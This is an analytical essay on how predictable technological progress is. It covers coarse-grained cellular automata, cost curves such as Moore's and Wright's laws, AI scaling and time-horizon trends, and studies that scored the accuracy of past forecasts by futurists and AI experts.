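Rule 146, for example, produces a seemingly random pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its row of cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a block stays black only if both its neighbours are black. Every black stretch therefore loses one block from each end at each step of the new rule. Anyone can work out that a stretch of a million black blocks will be gone after 500,000 such steps without running the automaton.

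Israeli and Goldenfeld found some summary of this kind for 240 of the 256 rules. They failed with the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror-image and colour-swapped versions. Twelve of the 16 produce random-looking patterns, but the other four are fairly simple, so the failures weren't limited to the most complicated rules. They may have failed only because they lacked computing power, since there are 65,534 useful ways to summarise a block of four cells as black or white, and more than four billion for a block of five.

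The figure of 240 makes the method look more powerful than it is. As far as Israeli and Goldenfeld knew, rule 110 was the only one of the 256 that anyone had proved irreducible, because with the right starting row it can carry out any computation. One of their summaries of rule 110 reduces the 64 possible patterns in a block of six cells to 63, so it leaves out almost no detail. Another records only whether a block of five has the pattern white, black, white, black, white. Rule 110 never produces that pattern, so the forecaster can predict only that it will be absent.

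Israeli and Goldenfeld later reported a better case in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. An automaton with 14 colours that can imitate every other automaton has a summary in which nothing ever changes. The summary keeps track of three kinds of lasting structure and omits the complicated activity around them. However, the automaton's inventors had left part of its rule unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps by letting cells keep their colours, which probably helped produce this result.

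The same paper treats rule 184 as a model of traffic, in which each black cell is a car that moves one cell to the right whenever that cell is empty. Summarising the cells in pairs separates empty road, flowing traffic and jams. On a circular road, the number of cars is enough to predict how many will eventually move at each step, whatever their starting positions. If the road has 100 cells, 30 cars will all end up moving freely, but with 70 cars, only 30 will eventually be able to move at each step.

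These results show that a process with irreducible details can have a predictable summary. Wolfram himself accepted that irreducible systems can have pockets of predictability. But the results don't guarantee that anybody will care about the predictable summary, and nobody has a complete list of rules for technology to test in this way. So forecasters have to check the record to see whether any summary of technology has behaved regularly.

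### Costs that fall at a steady rate

Researchers have studied cost more than any other summary measure of a technology. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, and he eventually settled on a doubling time of two years. The general form of Moore's law is that the cost of a technology falls by a roughly constant percentage each year.

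The American engineer Theodore Wright had proposed a different law in 1936, after studying aircraft production. He found that the labour needed for each aeroplane fell by about 20 percent every time the total number built doubled. If $x$ is the number produced so far, Wright's law is

$$\text{cost} = B\,x^{-w}$$

where $B$ is a constant and a 20 percent fall per doubling makes $w$ about 0.32. On Wright's law, a government can make solar panels cheaper by buying more of them. On Moore's law, it can only wait.

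Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these laws and four others on 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer. The records covered 10 to 39 years. The team repeatedly fitted each law to the data up to some past year and compared its forecast with what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. A law combining the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the comparison.

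Moore's and Wright's laws perform almost equally because production has usually grown exponentially. If total output doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls by 20 percent every two years, as Moore's law predicts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that Wright's law was only slightly better and that the two usually err in the same direction. Records like these can't show whether buying more solar panels would lower their cost.

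J. Doyne Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, concentrated on how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost, $y$, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Each year the logarithm changes by a steady amount $\mu$ plus a random shock $n_t$, whose standard deviation is $K$. The shocks are permanent, so a bad year raises the starting point for every later year. If a forecaster estimates $\mu$ from $m$ past yearly changes and looks $\tau$ years ahead, the variance of her error is

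$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The $\tau$ term comes from future shocks, which add up year by year. The $\tau^2/m$ term comes from her imperfect knowledge of the drift, since a small mistake in the yearly rate is multiplied by the number of years.

Suppose a technology has been getting cheaper with $\mu = -0.10$ and $K = 0.15$, which are close to the figures for solar panels, and she has 20 years of data. Her median forecast for 20 years ahead is $e^{-2}$, or 14 percent of today's cost. The standard deviation of the error is

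$$0.15 \times \sqrt{20 + \frac{400}{20}} \approx 0.95$$

One standard deviation either way multiplies or divides the cost by $e^{0.95}$, about 2.6, which gives a range from 5 to 35 percent of today's cost. The true cost should fall in that range about two times in three. She can't predict the cost precisely, but she has good reason to expect a large fall.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years from only six years of data each. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The main reason seems to be that good and bad years tend to come in runs. Their correction for this widens the range in the example to between 4 and 49 percent and gives about a 6 percent chance that the technology won't get cheaper at all.

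Their choice of technologies probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. They began with 66 and excluded 13 that showed no significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which ones to exclude. Removing half of the remaining technologies at random made little difference to the results, but that doesn't address this problem.

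Solar panels provide a test on data that Farmer and Lafond didn't have. In 2013 a panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity, and continuing the trend gives a median of about $0.27 for 2024. NREL, an American government laboratory, reported a global spot price of $0.09 in December 2024. After inflation, that is about a quarter of the median forecast, but just within two standard deviations of it. American buyers, who faced import duties, paid $0.29 on average. The comparison is rough because Farmer and Lafond used a different price series. A later extrapolation, in pv magazine's *Empirical approach shows PV is getting cheaper than all the forecasters expect* (2023), put the price at $0.097 in 2030, but the spot price was already below that by December 2024.

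### Artificial intelligence

Companies that train large AI models also rely on trends. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, found that loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, following a power law much like Wright's. Ten times as much computing cut the loss by roughly 11 percent. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing.

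It is harder to predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Suppose a model has to get five digits right to solve a sum. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50 to 90 percent, the share of sums it solves rises from $0.5^5$, or about 3 percent, to $0.9^5$, or about 59 percent. Anyone who looked only at finished sums would see almost no success and then a sudden improvement. Measuring accuracy on each digit would show the steady progress, but researchers often don't know which smaller steps a task depends on. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed attempts to predict performance on particular tasks from smaller models, and found predictable scaling in only 39 percent of cases.

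Broader measures have been steadier. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in November 2025. Growth has been roughly exponential, but the doubling time depends on where the fit begins. This matters a great deal for anyone extending the curve beyond Opus 4.5:

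| Data used from | Doubling time | Horizon one year later | Horizon two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 71 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 250 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours | 1,600 hours |

After two years the fastest of these forecasts is more than 20 times the slowest, although all three come from the same measurements.

The measurements have changed too. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) describes a correction that lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. At one doubling every four months, that amounts to less than six weeks of progress. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) reports a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter horizon, the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time.

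By then METR was running out of hard enough tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, testers need plenty of tasks that it fails. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR (June 2026) also described its figures for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as not robust. These figures don't show whether the trend has sped up, slowed down or continued since the spring.

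Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many tests into a single Capabilities Index, which still gives usable readings. The best score rose from 125.8 in March 2023, with GPT-4, to 150 in August 2025, with GPT-5. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, estimates recent growth at about 15 points a year. Extending that rate from GPT-5's score gives about 166 for September 2026. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a score of 167 for that OpenAI model, so the trend was accurate to within about a point over this short period.

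An earlier forecast would have been less accurate. The same Epoch analysis found that the best score had grown about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Extending that rate from GPT-4 gives about 153 for September 2026, which is too low by nearly 14 points, or about a year's progress at the newer rate.

### What a trend leaves out

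A forecaster who knew that the index would reach 167 wouldn't have known what the model could do. Chess ratings and cost curves have the same limitation. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied how manufacturers got better at making a fixed design, not how engineers came up with new ones. The cost of calculation has fallen through the changes from gears to vacuum tubes to transistors, but nobody could have predicted the transistor from a graph of costs in 1930. Stuart Kauffman's point that nobody can list a device's future uses applies even when its price is easy to forecast.

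Trends also end, often with little warning. The fastest ordinary computer processors ran at about 25 megahertz in 1989 and 3,800 megahertz in 2004, doubling roughly every two years. At that rate they would have reached about 3 million megahertz by 2024, but the fastest reached around 6,000, because chips that switched much faster would have overheated. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing with no such break. A forecaster who applied Farmer and Lafond's formula to processor speeds in 2004 would have been far too confident, because the formula estimates future shocks from past ones, and the past had been smooth.

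Many forecasters therefore build in a ceiling. According to the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), they most often use S-curves, which rise almost exponentially at first and then level off. But the early part of the curve contains little information about the ceiling. On the most common S-curve, a technology at 10 percent of its final level is only 10 percent below where pure exponential growth would have put it, a gap that ordinary year-to-year noise can easily hide. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) uses S-curves to forecast how much electricity solar panels will supply in 2050, with a 90 percent range of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year. The median, about 85, is similar to all the useful energy that people consume in a year today.

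Knowing what drives a trend can help a forecaster judge when it might break. AI developers have increased their computing power enormously since 2019, and they may be unable to keep doing so at the same rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how a slowdown would affect METR's time horizons. Because research progress in the model also depends on computing power, time horizons grow more slowly when computing power does. But the model assumes that AI systems won't improve their own software fast enough to make up for scarce hardware. If they did, the trend could bend upwards instead. Which will happen can't be determined from the data up to 2025, because computing power and time horizons grew together throughout.

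## How past technology forecasts turned out

Most people who write about the future claim that some device will exist by a certain date, or that it never will, without starting from a cost curve. Many of those dates have passed, and researchers have counted how many claims came true in several large collections.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. The top two ratings were "Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come true, and "Okay", for a good one. The bottom rating was "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average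 rating was "Okay" or better.

About 45 percent of the forecasts passed. The experts gave their best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to people's homes and the many uses of lasers. The lowest-rated forecasts were of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap defences against ballistic missiles.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list, which is ambiguous. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Luke Muehlhauser (2016), a researcher at Open Philanthropy, clarified what they meant by using their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. They would accept even-money bets on these, "give or take a factor of five". The most confident bet in that range is 5 to 1, a probability of 83 percent.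 If they considered everything on the first list likelier than that, they should have been right about at least 83 percent of it. Muehlhauser reasonably concluded that they were hugely overconfident.

Kahn and Wiener could have been hugely overconfident and still able to tell likelier inventions from less likely ones, which is all that prediction requires. Albright's figures can't show whether they had this ability, because the figures cover only the first list, the inventions they thought likelier. A success rate of 15 percent on the second list would have shown that they did, while a rate as high as the first list's would have made their sorting worthless.

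The accuracy of the 1967 forecasts also varied widely by subject. About 80 percent of those on computers and communication were good and timely, compared with less than half in the other fields. Albright attributed the difference to the fact that computing had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable for years, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

The economist John Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argued that some of the same forecasts failed even though the technology was feasible. Automated grocery stores were possible, he wrote, "but we don't want them". He was writing before self-service tills became common, so the lack of demand may have been temporary. He also thought that anyone in 1966 who extrapolated the recent pace of change would have expected far more progress in transport, materials and drugs than occurred, and would have underestimated only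 electronics.

### Why hit rates range from 14 to 76 percent

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, scored predictions by Americans from that period. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored forecasts that gave a year for a particular event. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, scored what five sources from the 1990s, one of them a novel, had predicted about land warfare in 2020.

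| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Americans' predictions, 1890–1940 | Varied | Fulfilled, or on the way to it | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 innovations listed in 1967 | Up to 33 | Average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Events with a predicted year | 1 to 10 | Happened within 30 percent of the time predicted | 38–39% |
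| Fye and colleagues | Events with a predicted year | 11 or more | The same | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements about military technology | 20 to 30 | Available by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Much of the gap between the last two rows comes from the scoring. Under Fye's rule, a 1980 forecast of an event in 2000 was a hit only if the event happened between 1994 and 2006, a margin of 30 percent of the 20 years. Kott and Perconti set no earliest date, so they counted a weapon that was ready ten years early as a full success, while Fye would have counted it as a miss.

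Kott and Perconti were generous in other ways. They dropped statements that were too vague to judge, and they counted a system if anyone in the world had tested it successfully, even if no army had bought it. Their ten judges were all senior scientists working for the US Army, and they gave their verdicts before 2020. But Kott and Perconti also deleted the forecasters' caveats, changing "possible, if research goes well" to "will be available", which made some forecasts harder to satisfy.

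Forecasts about weapons aimed at visible targets scored worst, averaging 50 percent, partly because of how they built the list. The nine statements in that group include one that laser weapons will not be available on aircraft or ground vehicles, and another that a laser on a combat aircraft will be able to destroy other aircraft. A similar pair concerns electromagnetic guns. The statements in each pair come from different authors who disagreed, and at most one of them could come true.

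Kott and Perconti concluded that the long-term future of technology "is not unknowable". Their evidence supports this for systems that engineers were already discussing. It is weaker for technology as a whole because, as they acknowledged, they didn't count technologies that had appeared by 2020 and that no one on the list had predicted. The other hit rates in the table also leave out such omissions.

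Fye's team came close to concluding that long-range forecasts do worse than random guesses. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, was not convinced by their model of random guessing, and it is hard to see what a good one would be. A coin flip would be right half the time about whether a president will still be in office next year, but nobody can say how often a random guess would be right about the year a new machine will appear.

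Comparisons within a single study are safer, because the same people applied the same rule. Of the nine attributes Fye's team examined, only the forecasting method and the number of years ahead had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (New Space Economy, 2026) describes an earlier report on this work that Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, prepared for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense in 2012. Forecasters who extended measured trends predicted timing more accurately than those who relied on opinion.

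More than one study has also found that forecasts about computing are more accurate than others. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about sensing, communication and cyber warfare averaged 87 percent accuracy, against 65 percent for weapons, armour and vehicles. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they couldn't explain why from their data. They also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. This presumably covers only events that have happened, since the error in a forecast of something that hasn't, such as human hibernation, can't yet be measured.

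Wise found that predictions of a technology's effects on society were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. George Cayley was fairly typical. He described air transport well, but he also hoped it would replace war as a contest between nations, which it did not.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics told him that nobody can say anything useful about the long-run future. In response, he had a small firm, Arb Research, score past predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and he reported the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He chose these three because they were famous for their fiction, not for being right about the future. Arb searched 475 files of their essays, books and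 interviews, about a third of their non-fiction.

Karnofsky's hit rates cover predictions made at least 30 years ahead and leave out those that Arb rated as ambiguous or as near misses. The last column gives the hit rates if all of these count as failures.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Hit rate if the unclear ones are misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
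| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction by how far it departed from what people at the time expected. Among the difficult predictions, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke got 14 right and 10 wrong, and Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their telephones. He also expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground.

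Karnofsky thought this record was "fine". Asimov impressed him but Heinlein didn't, and none of them seemed to have put much work into their predictions. He argued that today's AI forecasters, who survey experts and state probabilities, should do at least as well, and that people should take them seriously even if they only match Asimov.

The programmer Dan Luu thinks Karnofsky judged past forecasts too generously. Luu scored the predictions of people on Wikipedia's list of futurists, counting a prediction as correct only if it was true as written. Most predictions were too vague or too far in the future to score. Of the predictions he could score, the physicist Michio Kaku got 3 percent right, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7 percent and Patrick Dixon 10 percent.

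Kurzweil's 7 percent accuracy is far below the 86 percent his supporters claim. A business partner of his had counted 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", and cited a list on Wikipedia. Luu checked that list and accepted 4 of the 59 predictions he could rate, mostly safe ones such as the continued use of cochlear implants. Futurists tend to rate their own predictions generously. The futurist who writes the blog Hinesight put his own and his colleagues' accuracy at about 67 percent, and then found Albright's results sobering.

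People judging someone else's forecasts can disagree widely about their accuracy. In 1997 Justin Rye called Robert Heinlein's predictions for the year 2000 laughably inaccurate. The novelist John C. Wright reviewed the same predictions in *Robert Heinlein's Famous Predictions* and found them on the whole "both bold and accurate".

Luu is right that Arb gave credit for some statements that hardly predict anything. For example, it scored as unambiguously right a claim that computers' ability to foster human creativity "may well" be used to the full, which is compatible with almost any outcome. He is less convincing about a separate exercise on Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, in which volunteers gave each prediction a mark from true to false. Karnofsky reported that 52 percent of the predictions were flatly "false". Luu objected that such figures come from adding up the marks of volunteers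 who skipped whatever they liked, so they don't show what share of the predictions were true or false. Averaging each prediction's marks instead leaves only 3 of 105 predictions counted as true. But averaging pulls the marks towards the middle, and it also leaves only 32, or 30 percent, counted as false.

Strict scoring can also dismiss useful forecasts. In 1972 someone predicted that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It rose from 327 to about 370. Luu's method marks that prediction as false, the same as a prediction of teleportation, even though it was roughly right about how fast the gas was building up.

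How accurate forecasts appear to be depends as much on the choice of forecasters and questions as on the scoring. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his bets about the future, mostly by waiting for someone to make a rash claim and then betting against it. He bet, for example, that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and won by a month. His record is good evidence of judgement, but this approach would hardly ever make him the first to foresee a big change. Someone else could become famous for 20 correct predictions after making 500 wild ones.

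Luu thinks the best forecasters are people who know their subject in detail, such as Microsoft's leaders in the mid-1990s, who saw that the web browser might matter more than the operating system. But he admits that he chose his successful forecasters from memory, and Steve Ballmer, who later headed Microsoft, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market. Wise, who didn't pick his forecasters for their success, found that general technical expertise helped slightly at best and that expertise in the particular subject didn't help at all. Luu's rule may still be good advice, since a person with only a superficial idea of a technology has little to go on, but detailed knowledge doesn't seem to be enough.

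Muehlhauser drew a third conclusion, that the record is too poor for anyone to learn much from. Open Philanthropy paid Mullins for a new study of long-range forecasts, but Muehlhauser found that hard to learn from too. Many old forecasts can't be scored as right or wrong. In 1964, for example, "reliable weather forecasts" were predicted to be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate a reliable forecast has to be. Hardly any forecasters said how confident they were, and nobody asked ordinary educated people at the time to predict the same things, so there is nothing to compare the experts with.

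Luu seems to be right that the overall hit rates, 45 percent and 7 percent, don't mean much without knowing how hard the questions were. Karnofsky accepts this and instead reads the predictions and judges how surprising they would have been, which is sensible, but his own hopes could easily bias those judgments. Luu also doubts that stating probabilities makes modern forecasts much better. In one model that Karnofsky relied on, the chance of transformative AI ranges from 34 to 88 percent depending on how much cheaper computing becomes, and Luu thinks the model's builders simply guessed how much cheaper it would become.

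### Probabilities from 1988

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by asking experts for probabilities on questions with clear answers. His early results were discouraging. In 2015 he wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond "the excruciatingly obvious" and the occasional lucky hit. He had also collected 25-year forecasts but had not yet published how they turned out.

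In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) analysed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders over 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. They scored the forecasters by AUC, the probability that a forecaster rated a randomly chosen change that happened as more likely than a randomly chosen change that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecaster scores 1.

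*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89 on forecasts about nuclear weapons 25 years ahead. Borders were harder to forecast, and the forecasters scored only 0.86 even at five years. Specialists did no better than generalists on these forecasts.

These are very high scores for 25-year forecasts, though the questions were probably fairly easy. In 1988 anyone who followed the news would have rated Pakistan as more likely than Denmark to build a bomb. Tetlock's team had deliberately chosen things that change slowly. AUC also doesn't measure how confident people were, so a forecaster who gave Pakistan 2 percent and Denmark 1 percent would get the maximum score for that pair. The forecasters also only had to predict who would acquire an existing weapon. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that forecasting fails beyond five or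 ten years on every subject.

### What the forecasters missed

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Clarke attributed failed forecasts to two kinds of mistake. In a failure of nerve, an expert has all the relevant facts but can't accept what they imply. In a failure of imagination, a vital fact is still undiscovered, and the expert doesn't allow for that possibility.

One of his examples of the first kind was A. W. Bickerton, a chemist who argued in 1926 that nobody could shoot anything to the Moon. He wrote that a gram of nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500 calories, while lifting a gram out of the Earth's gravity takes about 15,000. Both figures were about right, but a rocket burns most of its propellant near the Earth and has to lift only what is left the rest of the way, as Tsiolkovsky's equation had shown 23 years earlier.

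Clarke's example of the second kind was the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who declared in 1835 that people would never learn what the stars are made of. Within 25 years Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen had shown how to identify elements from the light they give off.

Both of the failures Clarke described lead people to predict too little, whereas most of the failures in the scoring studies are things that forecasters predicted and nobody delivered. This is partly because the studies score lists of things that somebody expected, which leave out things that nobody did. Clarke himself erred mostly by predicting too much. In 1960 he imagined that fusion-powered factories might be extracting metals from the sea before the end of the century.

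*Profiles of the Future* also has a table that sorts inventions by whether people had expected them. The expected ones include flying machines, submarines, spaceships and robots, as well as immortality and invisibility. The unexpected ones include X-rays, radio, photography, sound recording and the transistor. Most of these required a scientific discovery first, so the table fits the narrower version of Popper's argument quite well. Immortality and invisibility also show that people can expect an invention for centuries without any guarantee that it will ever be built.

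Clarke thought the two groups also differed in whether people from earlier centuries could have understood them. He wrote that Galileo or Benjamin Franklin, if shown a diesel engine or a helicopter, would soon see how it worked. But he thought that anyone born before the twentieth century, however intelligent, would find the parts of a television or a nuclear reactor incomprehensible, because they would lack the mental framework to understand them.

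Galileo probably could not have worked out how later technology functions just by looking at it, but he could have learned. The German physicist Arnold Sommerfeld was born in 1868 and finished his doctorate in 1891, before anyone had discovered X-rays, radioactivity or the electron. He was 56 when quantum mechanics, a strange new framework, arrived. Within a few years he had used it to explain how metals conduct electricity and had written a textbook on it.

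Most studies that score forecasts don't measure whether the forecaster could have understood what happened. The six failed forecasts below differ in what the forecaster lacked and in how much teaching would have been needed to supply it.

| Miss | What happened | What was missing | What it would have taken to understand the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comte, 1835: nobody will learn what stars are made of | Chemists and physicists could tell from starlight by the 1860s | An undiscovered fact | A demonstration with a flame and a prism |
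| Ernest Rutherford, 1933: power from atoms is "moonshine" | The first reactor ran in 1942 | An undiscovered fact (nuclear fission) | A short paper; physicists grasped fission within weeks of its discovery |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967: people will hibernate for months by 2000 | Nobody has done it | Knowledge of how hard the biology is | Nothing beyond ordinary biology |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967: engineers will excavate with nuclear explosives | Governments tried it and stopped | A sense of what the public would accept | Nothing new |
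| Asimov, 1964: no mention of computer networks in his article on 2014 | ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, began in 1969 | Attention to an idea that engineers were already discussing | An afternoon with one of those engineers |
| Kurzweil, 2001: within ten years, medicine will add over a year to life expectancy each year | It added a fraction of a year | A careful look at figures he could have checked | Nothing new |

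According to Gizmodo, Asimov also expected colonies on the Moon, which made sense in 1964, before Americans began to ask why they should spend so much on space. Kurzweil rounded the yearly gain in life expectancy up to almost half a year, but Luu puts it at 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

Comte and Rutherford lacked facts that nobody had yet, and the others misjudged difficulty, public opinion or evidence that was already available. None of them failed because the subject was beyond human comprehension. Forecasters have also underestimated technologies. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* describes the success of mobile phones as a surprise even to some of the people promoting them, who understood the telephone but misjudged how many people would want to carry one.

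This weakens the argument that failed forecasts show future technology to be beyond human understanding. But it can't rule out that some technology will be. Humans designed every machine in these studies, so at least one person must have understood each machine well enough to make it. A technology that no human could comprehend would have to come from a nonhuman mind, and the record up to 2000 contains no nonhuman inventors.

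### Forecasts of artificial intelligence

AI forecasts can be checked sooner, because many predict a test score only a year or two ahead. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt published forecasts he had commissioned of several AI test scores for June 2022. The best AI system then solved about 7 percent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent, and the actual result was 50.3 percent. But on a test of recognising images subtly altered to fool AI systems, they expected 70.4 percent and the best system scored 66.6 percent.

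A larger exercise in 2022 brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-range questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about the long-run threat from AI. Four months of discussion barely changed either group's views, although the organisers rewarded people for sharing their best arguments.

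Some of the short-range forecasts can now be checked, though the ones about human extinction cannot. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave 8.6 percent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal standard.

A single surprise proves little, since events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. But the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, also compared forecasts with results on three other AI benchmarks. Across all four, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the specialists 24.6 percent. The same advances in language models lay behind all four results, so the superforecasters' errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, and the specialists'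 errors to one smaller mistake. In 2026 the institute reported that the median expert on a newer panel also seemed to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

Other forecasters have expected progress to come sooner than it did. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Early in 2026 they graded its predictions for 2025. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, but the measurable quantities had advanced at only about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, something the scenario places two years away would take about three.

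Forecasters seldom mark down their own work like this, and they could do it here because they had given specific numbers. Most of the numbers they could check were test scores and company finances from the scenario's first months, when it largely follows existing trends. The scenario's most important claim is that progress will speed up sharply once AI systems do most of the research. A slow first year suggests that the dates are too early, but it is only weak evidence about whether that acceleration will happen.
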